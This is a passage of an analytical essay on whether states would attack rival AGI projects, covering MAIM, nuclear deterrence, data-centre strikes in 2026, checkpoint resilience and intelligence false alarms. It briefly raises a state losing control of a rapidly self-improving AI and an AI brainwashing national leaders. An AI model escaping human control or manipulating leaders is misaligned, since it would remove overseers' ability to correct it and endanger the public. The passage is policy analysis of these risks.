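Published estimates of how likely such an attack is vary widely. Patell and Guest place the proponents of MAIM at the high end and Burdette and Demelash at the low end. Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that war over AGI is unlikely. They also find that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

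Even a state with a monopoly on AGI expects to lose ground, because its rivals may catch up. It has less to fear than a state without AGI, but it knows that the technology works and may be able to attack with much less danger to itself.

The two-period model gives the same ranking. Suppose a state with the only AGI has a 90% chance of winning a war today, but only a 50% chance once its rival has AGI too. It should be willing to accept war losses of up to 8 years' worth of the stake, twice the limit for the evenly matched states. This result depends on AGI quickly giving its owner a large military advantage. A monopoly that brought only economic growth would make attacking much less tempting.

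The finding also changes which state is more likely to attack. If the United States gets AGI first, which its current lead makes more likely, the greater danger may be an American attack to stop China from catching up. China would have reason to fear this in advance, which would make American promises of restraint even harder to believe.

Clark also concludes from the RAND study that the risk of conflict depends largely on whether leaders believe in powerful AI. People who warn governments that AGI will transform the world may therefore make a preventive attack more likely, though Clark recognises that not telling leaders seems crazy too. It may help to tell leaders how uncertain the forecasts are as well as how large the effects could be.

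RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* argues that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to attack especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks against an unclear danger. The paper classifies the ways states might respond when a rival seems about to win the race, or when others challenge their established lead. It concentrates on preventive action and draws on the history of power shifts and nuclear proliferation.

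Both effects are plausible, because leaders can be uncertain about different things. A leader who doubts that AGI would be decisive has a reason to wait, while one who is sure it would be but doesn't know when it will arrive has a reason to act early, because proof may come too late to act on.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) give several reasons to doubt that states would attack. They argue that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical, and that an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless.

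The expectation that policymakers will be dismissive is the weakest of these reasons. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Both suggest that scepticism may not restrain American leaders for long, though neither shows that they would go to war over AI. The nuclear objection is stronger, although Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think states would be especially likely to take such a risk again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

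An attack might also grow out of the serious dispute that the United States and China already have over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to increase the chance that a crisis there turns into war. A government that would never start a war over a training run might be less willing to back down over Taiwan if it believed its position would soon be much worse.

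## Whether sole possession of AGI would be decisive

The argument for attacking a rival's AI project assumes that the project would give the rival a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way against all other states and to keep that position. That requires much more than being the most powerful country in the world. The United States has far more wealth and nuclear warheads than North Korea but has failed to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

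*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposed MAIM, distinguishes two degrees of superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most disputes, but a nuclear-armed rival could still retaliate. Only a "strategic monopoly" is a decisive strategic advantage, since a state that held one would be safe even from nuclear retaliation and would have its rivals at its mercy.

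A state would need more than AGI to reach that position. It would have to turn the AI's ideas into working weapons before its rivals copied the system or adapted to it, while keeping the AI under control. Above all, it would have to reduce the damage each nuclear rival could do in a second strike to a level it could tolerate. The United States would have to do this for Russia as well as China.

Suppose a rival has 500 warheads, a surprise attack destroys 95 per cent of them, and missile defences stop 90 per cent of the rest. On average,

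500 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 2.5

warheads get through. If each warhead's fate is independent of the others', the chance that none gets through is about 8 per cent. To raise that chance to 90 per cent with the same surprise attack, the defences would have to stop about 99.6 per cent of the surviving warheads. In reality the fates would not be independent. A method of finding submarines that failed against one would probably fail against the whole fleet, and all of the fleet's warheads would survive together.

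### The case that AGI could be decisive

The best argument that sole possession of AGI would be decisive rests on the speed of research rather than on any particular weapon. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. In theory, these would do the work of a million researchers, but the argument needs only a tenfold acceleration, which would fit a decade of AI development into a year. A rival six months behind would then lack the equivalent of five years of progress at the old pace. They call this process an "intelligence recursion" and think the resulting lead could last for years or indefinitely.

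The leading state could then use its AI to invent weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that it could gain subnuclear dominance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. For a monopoly, they suggest sensors that make the ocean "transparent" and reveal submarines, AI that locates every mobile missile launcher, and a missile shield. They also allow for weapons nobody has thought of yet. They compare a state with the only superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

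This route has a serious problem, which Hendrycks and colleagues recognise. They believe a state that ran an intelligence recursion at full speed with today's safeguards would probably lose control of it. The state would then have no advantage, but its rivals would have just as much reason to be afraid.

Jim Mitre of RAND raised a similar possibility before a Senate subcommittee in March 2025, drawing on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd. In *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of humans. Such a model might yield a "wonder weapon", for instance a first cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not launch one in return. The attacker would gain a large advantage, but the victim would still have its nuclear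 missiles.

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) discusses a claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that superintelligent AI could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. If he is right, the first nuclear state to build such a system would soon be the only nuclear state, and could demand tribute or annex territory.

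Goldstein and Salib aren't sure he is right. Nuclear weapons are old and fairly simple machines. They are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly. Many are on submarines, where the way sound travels through churning seawater limits what any sensor can detect. The systems that transmit launch orders might be easier to hack.

A less exotic version of the argument is that the leading state could use AI to outproduce its rival. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), AI could cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then build enough hardware to make an attack on a rival's nuclear forces realistic, while the rival struggled to build countermeasures fast enough. This is the most plausible route to a monopoly because it relies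 mainly on quantity. But the buildup would be slow and hard to hide, and the rival could respond while it was under way.

### Fearon's case against a disarming strike

James Fearon, the political scientist who described the commitment problem, argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that AGI will not undo the effects of nuclear weapons. He uses "AGI" to include superintelligence.

Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he argues that the size of nuclear weapons matters less than the fact that a state can use them on an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and about 2 per cent of China's. Before 1945, a state that small would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. With nuclear weapons, North Korea is quite secure against invasion.

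Fearon writes that nuclear weapons have changed war between great powers from something like a wrestling match into something like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still accept more risk, and it will accept a great deal to protect its own survival. AGI might make its owner enormously rich without changing this. To avoid this contest over risk, the owner would have to destroy its rival's nuclear forces in a first strike or build a nearly perfect defence against them.

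Fearon objects to arguments that assume AGI could do anything physics allows. If it could, he says, the only rational policy would be to destroy AI research everywhere, including at home, because nobody could trust even their own government with AGI. He therefore looks for things that AGI could not do. It could not predict which way a general would attack if the general decided by tossing a coin in private. Nor could it predict whether a war in 2028 would turn nuclear, because that would depend on too many events that no one can observe.

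These limits apply to a disarming strike. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. AGI might help a great deal with the analysis, but the attack would still depend on thousands of sensors, missiles and people working as intended. If a plan had 1,000 steps that all had to succeed, and each had a 99.9 per cent chance of success, the plan would work only 37 per cent of the time. A real plan would include backups, which would improve the odds.

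But the attacker would have no reliable way to learn those odds. Engineers can correct an air traffic system's faults as it runs every day, but nobody can rehearse a surprise attack on another country's entire nuclear arsenal. Simulations would rest on assumptions, and it would be hard to tell whether an AI's forecast was an improvement or badly misleading. This is Fearon's best point, because even a more intelligent AI would still need data to make a reliable forecast.

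The defender can also make the problem harder. It can deploy decoys, move its weapons at random, or keep more bombers in the air. If submarines became easy to find in the oceans, the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior and China could put them in Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy ships. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from so many sensors may be beyond any computer, even a quantum computer. Such problems often have good approximate solutions, so an attacker might still do fairly well. But if it missed one submarine, that submarine could destroy several of the attacker's cities.

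A cyberattack could disable a rival's command systems only for a time, so an attacker trying to disarm the rival would then need to bomb it or overthrow its government. Nuclear systems are already partly air-gapped (physically separate from outside networks), and Fearon expects states to separate them more rigorously if the threat grows. For orders that have to travel by radio, he suggests combining encryption with random codes printed on paper.

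### Why a missile shield would not be enough

Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence is even less likely than a disarming strike. Some missiles can change course unpredictably in flight, and decoys would multiply the number of objects the defender has to track. An attacker worried that AGI would take over its communications with a missile could program the missile on an isolated computer before launch and not contact it afterwards.

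Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. A rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country, perhaps along drug traffickers' routes, or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. Fearon doubts that AGI could guarantee detection of smuggled devices without near-universal mind control. He concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he suspects that there would then be several more serious problems than nuclear weapons.

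He treats the disarming strike and the shield mostly as separate problems, but an attacker would combine them. In the 500-warhead example, raising both success rates to 99 per cent would give a 95 per cent chance that nothing got through. This makes a monopoly somewhat more conceivable than it seems when each half has to be perfect alone. But the attacker would still have to trust two 99 per cent figures that it had never been able to test against a real enemy.

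More importantly, Fearon's conclusion applies only to a state with "well-postured" nuclear forces, and keeping them that way takes time and money. If AGI weakened a rival's second strike faster than the rival could restore it, the interval might be dangerous. Fearon recognises that some of the repairs would be dangerous too, and Goldstein and Salib describe several. A government could give more people the authority to launch, in case drones assassinated its leader. It could build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the launch. It could also threaten to ruin the climate by detonating a hidden stockpile in place, a threat that missile defence could not counter. All of these measures would make a disarming strike less attractive, but they would also make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

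AGI could matter a great deal even without defeating nuclear deterrence. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He also thinks one-sided superiority in cyberwarfare could greatly strengthen conventional operations, at least for a while. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the survival of the United States. They think that if the United States lost the AI race, it could no longer police the world but could still defend its own territory.

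That would be a serious loss, and an American government might take large risks to avoid it. But subnuclear dominance of this kind gives a much weaker reason to attack a nuclear power than a monopoly would, because a state that keeps its second-strike capability does not have to choose between war now and subjugation later.

### From a model to national power

In his study for CNAS, Stokes asks how a country with AGI would gain power from it. He considers five ways in which AGI could affect the balance between the United States and China: faster economic growth, influence over what people around the world read and believe, new military capabilities, a loss of control over the AI, and the political effects of the other four. A loss of control could hurt the country that built the system. Even where AGI can do something useful, it has to do it more cheaply than the alternatives, and Stokes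 thinks turning AGI into power could sometimes prove unworkable.

Fearon argues that even if AGI designed a brilliant swarm of drones, people would still have to build factories, organise production and retrain the armed forces. Each step involves thousands of decisions by people with different aims and knowledge. AGI could speed up some of this work, but it could not make those people agree. Mitre points out that the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than being the first to invent it. On that evidence, a country that reached AGI second could end up stronger than the one that reached it first.

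In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that there will be a clear "first." He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly, with large gains in some fields and small ones in others, so that neither country would suddenly face a rival ahead in everything. He argues that biology and strategic decision-making are so complicated that even a very intelligent AI would not produce results in proportion to its intelligence. Where it did help, scientists would still have to confirm its discoveries and factories would still have to make its products.

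Mazarr's argument is stronger against the idea of a sudden leap than against a lead that grows steadily. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a recursion need not be explosive to outpace rivals, and uneven progress could still be dangerous if AI became strong in cyberwarfare early. But slower change weakens the case for a preventive attack even if the final shift is large, because it gives the rival years to copy the technology, protect its nuclear forces or negotiate.

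Together, these arguments make a strategic monopoly unlikely, though not impossible, at least in the first years after AGI. The objections about factories and armies weaken if AI and robots take over more of the work, but the objection about testing a disarming strike would remain.

### How a false belief could lead to an attack

Leaders will act on what they believe about AGI, and they may be wrong. Even if China's nuclear forces could survive anything an American AGI devised, Chinese leaders who believed otherwise would have the same motive to attack American data centres as if the danger were real.

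In Fearon's argument, the impossibility of testing a disarming strike is reassuring because it gives an American president good reason not to try one. But it also contributes to China's fear of such a strike, because China cannot test whether its deterrent would survive. The president would need to be nearly certain of success before attacking, whereas a Chinese leader might be alarmed by a 10 per cent chance that the deterrent would fail.

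Fear of losing its nuclear deterrent would also push China to act at a bad time. A Chinese leader who expects AGI to cancel nuclear deterrence next year has to attack this year, before the United States can stop China's nuclear weapons but while it can still retaliate with its own. That would be desperate, but a leader who felt sure of being disarmed later might do it.

Several contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues see a similar danger. Karl Mueller thinks leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for stability than how quickly it is actually approaching. Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent. He blames the speed of the competition, because it encourages companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Sarah Kreps thinks the greater danger is a long period in which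 neither side knows what the other has, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer.

Kreps has a good argument for transparency, but a weaker one for speed. If a race moved faster while both programmes stayed secret, governments would have less time to correct their mistakes about each other and more reason to fear a sudden shift in power.

Some evidence suggests that such beliefs affect what officials recommend. In RAND's "moonshot" exercise, participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Their advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Because the exercise used invented facts, it can't show whether a president would order an attack. But it suggests that officials could disagree about whether to act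 because they define AGI differently, before anyone has checked the evidence.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise attributes an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. If that expectation is mistaken, correcting it would make both countries safer. But a public assurance that AGI is not decisive would have little credibility if it came from the leading country's government.

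### What American and Chinese leaders believe

American officials have been more open than Chinese ones to the idea that AGI would be decisive. Transformer reports that this belief spread in the Biden administration after ChatGPT's release. The administration had imposed its first sweeping controls on chip exports to China a month earlier, in October 2022, so the controls are weak evidence that fear of AGI was already driving policy. But some of the people behind them had thought about extreme risks for years, including Jason Matheny, who had researched threats to human existence at Oxford.

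The assumption seems to have persisted under President Trump. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* criticises Washington for assuming that it is in a decisive race with Beijing, citing the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as an example. An official could believe the race is decisive for economic reasons, without having a precise theory of how AGI would defeat Chinese submarines or ever considering a disarming strike. Mazarr also finds that American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, which gives them little reason to attack for now.

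The evidence is mixed on whether and how far China is pursuing AGI. Stokes interprets China's behaviour through four lenses and concludes that no single one is enough, and that China's approach is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. An American official could therefore cite real evidence for either a determined Chinese AGI programme or a largely commercial one.

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee in April 2026 that the stated goal of Chinese policymakers is to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, not to achieve AGI (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*).

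The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, a proponent of MAIM, had given more weight to China's ambitions. SCSP (2025) pointed to two Chinese national programmes that openly aim at AGI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. It also cited Xi Jinping's statements that China must lead the world in AI by 2030, and noted that the United States had no named national programme for AGI.

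These accounts are compatible. A government can pay institutes to pursue AGI while putting most of its effort into using AI in factories, hospitals and offices. It can also want to lead in AI without believing that AGI would let one country dominate the rest. The two institutes are good evidence that parts of the Chinese state want AGI, but not of what Xi thinks it would do to the nuclear balance.

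*Reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, an article in the Chinese military's official newspaper, PLA Daily, discusses whether AGI would change the violent and coercive character of war. It describes a common view that large AI models only improve existing weapons and cannot bring about a true military revolution. The article attributes this view to others, so it is better evidence of a debate than of official doctrine.

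Mazarr interprets most reports as showing that Chinese experts do not currently expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. They see a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model, and they expect freely available Chinese models to win users abroad. Participants in an expert workshop similarly warned against treating the competition as a simple or symmetric race (Federation of American Scientists, 2026).

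If this picture is right, China has less reason to attack than its lag behind the United States would suggest, because its leaders do not think they are about to lose everything. Mazarr warns that a single dramatic breakthrough could change their minds. American preparations to bomb Chinese data centres might too, since they would show Beijing that Washington considered AGI worth a war.

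## What an attack could stop, and for how long

Even a government convinced that a rival's AGI would be decisive has little reason to attack unless the attack would stop the project or delay it long enough to matter. The length of the delay depends on what the attacker destroys, because a rival can replace some parts of an AI project in days but would need years to replace others.

### The parts of an AI project

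In *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), Mark Beall, who used to work at the Pentagon, contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons, which require enrichment plants and leave radiological traces. He writes that AGI needs compute, electricity and expertise, and that these already exist in dozens of facilities around the world. An AI project gives an attacker more targets than a nuclear program does, but the rival can do without most of them.

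The building is the easiest large part of a data centre to replace. The American company xAI says that in 2024 it took 122 days to turn a disused factory in Memphis into a working data centre with 100,000 chips. However, xAI was able to buy the chips and was not under attack.

How quickly electricity returns depends on what the attacker hits. In October 2026 a Ukrainian drone attack stopped a data centre in the Russian city of Vladimir and damaged nearby substations. According to The Free Press Journal's *Drones Strike Third Yandex Data Centre, Disrupts 80+ Services Across Russia*, crews had restored about 80 per cent of the power in the affected areas by Sunday morning, hours after the attack. But the largest transformers can take years to replace because manufacturers build them to order. Generators can supply some of the missing power at a higher price.

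Chips are the hardest physical part to replace, particularly for China. Export controls already leave Chinese developers short of compute, so a Chinese company that lost tens of thousands of Nvidia chips could not simply order more. An American company could, but it would have to wait behind other buyers, and many of its new chips would come from Taiwan. Bombing a chip plant would make later losses harder to replace, since a new plant takes years to build, but it would not interrupt a training run that already had its chips.

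The weights are the easiest part to protect. During training, developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state from which they can resume. A checkpoint is several times larger than the finished weights but still fits on a few hard drives. A developer that keeps recent checkpoints in another city would lose only hours or days of training progress if its data centre burned down.

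Once training is over, a strike cannot take the model away from a state that has kept a copy. Three standard servers, each with eight Nvidia H200 chips, have enough memory to run the two-terabyte model described earlier, and they would fit in almost any building. Destroying the large data centres would still prevent the state from running the thousands of copies it would need to speed up its own AI research.

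Theft creates a similar problem. If China stole the weights of an American model, both countries would have the model, and no strike could reverse that. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage writes that the leading AI companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers from stealing their models. He thinks the main limit on other states would then be their computing power for adapting and running what they stole. An attack on data centres could reduce that computing power, but only while the chips remained out of use.

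Researchers are slow to replace because they take years to train. Beall warns that top AI scientists could become targets for assassination. But a leading project employs hundreds of them, and much of what each one knows is also known to colleagues or recorded in internal documents or published papers. Their know-how would also help a project recover from the loss of its hardware. A team starting again would already know which experiments had failed, so its second attempt should be faster.

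### How long a partial loss delays training

Suppose a training run has six months left when an attack removes 30 per cent of its compute, and its saved progress survives. The remaining work would take 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as long, so the run would need about eight and a half more months instead of six.

More generally, if an attack removes a share f of the compute and the rival replaces none of it, R months of remaining work take

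R/(1 − f) months.

If the rival replaces the lost compute after T months, while the run is still under way, the run is delayed by f × T months. The table gives the total time needed to finish the six months of work.

| Share of compute lost | Rival replaces none | Rival replaces it after 18 months | Rival replaces it after 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.6 months | 8.6 months | 6.9 months |
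| 50% | 12 months | 12 months | 7.5 months |
| 90% | 60 months | 22.2 months | 8.7 months |
| 100% | Never finishes | 24 months | 9 months |

If the attacker destroys all the large sites, the delay equals the time the rival needs to rebuild, regardless of how much work it had left. To cause a delay of years, an attacker therefore has to destroy nearly everything and keep the rival from replacing it. Against China or the United States, that would mean sustained attacks on the territory of a nuclear power.

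A 30 per cent loss would gain the attacker very little by comparison. In the earlier bargaining example, each year of delay preserved 0.3 of the disputed stake. A delay of two and a half months would preserve about 0.06 of one year's stake, which would hardly justify a serious risk of war.

The attacker might not achieve even that, because a government in an emergency could replace the run's lost chips with chips taken from chatbots, online shopping and other research. Suppose the run uses 30 per cent of the country's suitable chips and could move freely to any of the others. The attacker would have to destroy 70 per cent of the country's suitable chips before the run slowed at all, and 79 per cent to cut the run's compute by 30 per cent and cause the delay of two and a half months.

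In practice the run could not move so freely, because chips differ and training works best when fast connections link them. The calculation also leaves out the time engineers would need to find working machines and set them up. If no checkpoints survived, the developer would have to start from the beginning. A ten-month run that was four months in would then need another 14.3 months at 70 per cent of its former speed, instead of 8.6. But storing checkpoints elsewhere is so cheap that an attacker should not count on destroying them all.

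### Sabotage and kinetic strikes

Sabotage can damage a project without destroying its buildings. Beall mentions cyberweapons that corrupt training runs. If the developers noticed such an attack at once, they could reload the last good checkpoint and lose perhaps a day. If they took six weeks to notice, they would lose those six weeks plus the time needed to find the cause. They might also spend months checking sound work because they no longer trusted their systems.

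A hidden attack can therefore cause a longer delay than an obvious one. But once the developers discover it, they can fix the weakness it exploited and look for others, so the attacker may not be able to use the same method again.

Sabotage is also easier to deny. Kreps and colleagues, summarising Karl Mueller's chapter in their edited volume, observe that a large kinetic strike would be obvious, while cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations could remain covert. Threats of retaliation are weaker against an attacker that the victim cannot identify. This makes sabotage tempting, but a very damaging campaign would be hard to keep secret. A rival might put one failed training run down to bad luck, but after three it would probably suspect an attack.

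A kinetic strike does its damage immediately, and the effects last until the victim replaces the equipment, which could take much longer than reloading a checkpoint. It also gives the victim a clear reason to retaliate.

### The attacks on data centres in 2026

Iran's attack on Amazon data centres in March 2026 provides some evidence of how long the damage from a kinetic strike can last. On 1 March, a few days into the war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, a data-centre research organisation, called this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The attack shut down two of the three "availability zones" in Amazon's UAE region. These zones are separate groups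 of data centres, meant to keep one failure from stopping everything.

Fires, flooding from fire-suppression systems, and cooling failures added to the damage from the explosions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

Amazon repeatedly lengthened its estimate of the recovery time. It first expected recovery to take at least a day, but soon called it "prolonged", according to a Reuters report in Tuoi Tre News, *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*. On 30 April, Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) listed 37 services as still disrupted in the UAE.

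Bahrain fared worse. It lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). In September, Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. In late October, nearly eight months after the first strikes, service was still out in Bahrain and parts of the UAE, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Amazon did not plan another update on Bahrain until early 2027.

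A few drones can therefore close a large data centre for most of a year. But the outage lasted that long partly because the danger continued. Iran attacked the Bahrain sites more than once, and Amazon had little reason to hurry expensive chips back into range of Iranian missiles. A government that believed it was racing for AGI would probably take more risks and spend more to rebuild.

Most of Amazon's customers did not have to wait for the repairs. The company said that most had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). A dispersed national AI programme could recover in the same way if it had spare capacity at home. The move would be harder than it was for an ordinary business, because a training run may need tens of thousands of closely linked chips. Unlike Amazon's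 customers, the programme also could not rely on data centres abroad.

A closer parallel came in October 2026, when Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's leading internet company. The first, at Sasovo, housed two of the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train its language models, according to Reuters's *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026). The third data centre, at Vladimir, housed the remaining supercomputer. President Zelensky described the strikes as a tit-for-tat response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres, and Ukraine was not trying to stop Russia from reaching AGI.

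Yandex restored its ordinary services fairly fast. Vedomosti (2026), a Russian business newspaper, reports that it opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, which usually takes months, and had its key services working again by the end of October. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* reports that the company recovered 97.16 per cent of the affected customer data, and that customers who had switched on its backup tools lost nothing. An AI developer that copied its checkpoints to another site could expect the same protection.

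The damage to the supercomputers is harder to establish. Four computing specialists feared that soot had entered through cooling systems that draw in outside air, causing short circuits and corrosion. Cleaning the machines could take months, and replacing their Nvidia chips could take years, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026). Eleven days later, Yandex announced that all three supercomputers were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer sites, though they were not yet back online (The Moscow Times, *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says*, 2026).

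Yandex has an obvious interest in playing down the damage, while the specialists were estimating it from outside. An attacker would also have to estimate damage from outside, and satellite images can show a burnt roof but not whether the circuit boards underneath still work. If American leaders could not tell whether an attack had gained them two months or two years, they might feel pressure to strike again.

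A second attack would probably be harder. Ukraine's digital minister told Reuters that the country was moving digital infrastructure underground after the Russian strikes. The UAE is considering spreading out a planned five-gigawatt AI campus, according to EnterpriseAM. China and the United States have far more money and land to do the same, and either could start before an attack.

### Knowing when to strike

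An attacker also has to know when the rival is getting close to AGI. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, criticizes MAIM, which depends on rivals being able to watch each other's progress. Arnold thinks a government could easily raise a false alarm or miss a real warning. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that China was about to build superintelligence. Or it might overlook a powerful new model design and do nothing until China had won.

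A simple calculation shows how common false alarms could be. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is within months of AGI. If it is, American intelligence has an 80 per cent chance of raising the alarm. If it isn't, there is still a 10 per cent chance of an alarm. The probability that an alarm is correct is then

(0.05 × 0.8)/(0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30.

About seven alarms in ten would be false. If better intelligence cut the chance of an alarm when there was no real case to 2 per cent, about 32 per cent of alarms would still be false. The agencies would still miss one real case in five.

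Arnold gives four reasons why intelligence might be this poor. Governments can watch data centres, chips and compute, but these may indicate progress less well than new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data. Progress could come in bursts too fast for spies to report. Development could be spread over many laboratories and sites. And spying could make the competition worse, because an agent who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it.

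Arnold thinks the United States is currently easier to spy on than China, because security at its laboratories is lax and its society is open. Chinese companies reveal a good deal by releasing their models, but they are harder for foreign agents to infiltrate. The United States might therefore be more likely than China to misjudge a secret project in the other country.

Arnold fears that an uncertain government would lean towards attacking, because it could lose everything if it missed a warning. This assumes AGI would be decisive, which is doubtful. A government could also lose everything if it attacked because of a false alarm and the attack led to nuclear war. A leader who takes both dangers seriously has no general reason to prefer attacking.

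Waiting for better evidence also shortens the delay that a partial attack can cause. A 30 per cent loss delays a run with six months left by about two and a half months, but a run with one month left by only about 13 days. A partial attack therefore causes the longest delay early in the run, when the attacker knows least about what it is attacking. Destroying every large site would still work late in the run, provided that the rival could not finish training elsewhere.

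### Whether there will be a visible threshold

A government might try to avoid these judgements by setting a rule in advance, such as attacking if a rival starts a training run above a certain size, but algorithmic progress would make the rule out of date. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result each year, a model that now takes 50,000 chips four weeks to train would take 12,500 chips the same time in two years. A limit set for today's methods would miss that run, and a lower limit would catch many harmless projects.

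Arnold's example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it for much less than American companies were spending on frontier models, and credited better algorithms for part of the saving. American policymakers and AI developers said they were surprised. But the case is better evidence that intelligence agencies can misjudge costs than that they would miss the arrival of AGI, because R1 was not a leap ahead of other models.

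Brundage cites the AI researcher Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" as a reason to keep counting chips. The lesson is that large amounts of computing power and data have tended to beat ingenious hand-designed methods. If this continues, a frontier project will still need enormous data centres, because its developers will use better algorithms to build a stronger model rather than a cheaper one. Counting chips would then still help to judge who could be in the lead, though it would not show when the leader was about to reach AGI.

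Dispersing training across several sites would further limit what an attack could stop. Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres, so a frontier run does not have to stay in one building. Dispersed training is less efficient because long-distance links are slower than those inside a data centre. But much of the newer training in programming and mathematics consists of running copies of a model to produce answers, and those copies can be far apart.

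If a rival divided its training run equally among ten sites, an attacker would have to destroy three to remove 30 per cent of the compute and nine to remove 90 per cent. The attacker would first have to find the sites, each of which would use a tenth of the power of a single large site and could look like an ordinary commercial data centre. A government watching only for one enormous project might never detect the run.

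Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, calls this period of uncertainty the "pre-AGI zone" and considers it more dangerous than AGI's arrival. She starts from political scientist Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. States that cannot tell whether a rival's measures are defensive or offensive assume they are offensive and respond with similar measures. Eventually, a state may think it rational to strike before it falls behind.

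She compares the situation to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The uncertainty could be worse with AI, because nobody can count models as they count missiles. Much of the progress is in private data and code, and companies make decisions that foreign governments may mistake for national policy.

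How long the danger would last depends on how far away AGI is. Kreps assumed in 2025 that it would take another 15 to 30 years. Brundage, writing in the same volume, expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, the ambiguous period would be short, but governments would have little time to learn to interpret the signs.

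Kreps wants states to reduce the uncertainty by publishing test results and letting others track compute, audit hardware and measure energy use. She admits that a state that disclosed more than its rival could end up at a disadvantage. These measures would help most in preventing false alarms, for instance by showing that a new Chinese data centre was serving customers rather than training a model. They would be less useful for detecting a breakthrough in algorithms, which might not be visible in chip or electricity use.

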